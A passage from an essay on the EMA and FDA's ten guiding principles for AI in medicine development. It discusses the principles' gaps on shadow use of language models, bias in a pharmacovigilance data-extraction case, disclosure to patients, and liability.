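| Public disclosure | Information for "the intended audience, including users and patients" | Missing for the wider public |
| Liability | "Legal" standards (third principle) | Missing |

The agencies do not mention "shadow use", in which analysts use language models for daily tasks and managers choose to ignore it, although Sassmannshausen writes that the document addresses this practice. A company can define a context of use and keep records only for tools that it knows about, so following the principles would mean finding out which tools its staff use, although none of the ten explicitly requires this.

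Bias is the most serious of the subjects that the principles only imply. Ropes & Gray's *Black boxes, white coats and red tape* (2026) warns that bias or hallucination during drug development could have severe consequences for patients. Bias is easy to overlook in a task that looks clerical. In the CIOMS case, fairness was marked "not applicable" because the model only extracted data and a person checked every result. Yet the lowest match scores were much lower for patient support programmes than for clinical studies. If reviewers miss some of the extra errors, safety records will be less accurate for people in those programmes than for trial participants. CIOMS recommends testing performance in relevant subgroups, and a company could start by comparing error rates by source, language and type of reporter.

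The EU's AI Act will rarely fill this gap, because most uses of AI in a medicine's life cycle fall outside its high-risk rules, as Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026) points out.

The tenth principle, on disclosure, includes patients and calls for plain language, but "intended audience" leaves the choice of audience to the company. A patient who reports a rash might want to know that a language model will read the report, and it is unclear whether this person counts as a user, a patient or neither. The agencies also don't ask anyone to publish test results. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* takes the regulators' longer papers to mean that companies should publish algorithms and training data where feasible. CIOMS accepts that trade secrets and privacy may prevent this. A summary of what the model does, how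 often it fails and in which kinds of report would reveal much less and be more useful to most readers than the code.

The omission of liability from the principles is easier to defend. Legislation, courts and contracts determine whether an injured patient can claim compensation, and from whom, and two medicines agencies can't change that in a list of principles. Responsibility to the regulator is separate, and the agencies could have kept the EMA's earlier statement that it lies with the company. In its worked case, CIOMS likewise leaves ultimate accountability with the company that holds the marketing authorisation, even though the vendor maintained the prompts and OpenAI supplied the model. One sentence in the joint principles stating that the company is responsible would have settled the point for every use of AI, without a threshold or a technical term that could go out of date.
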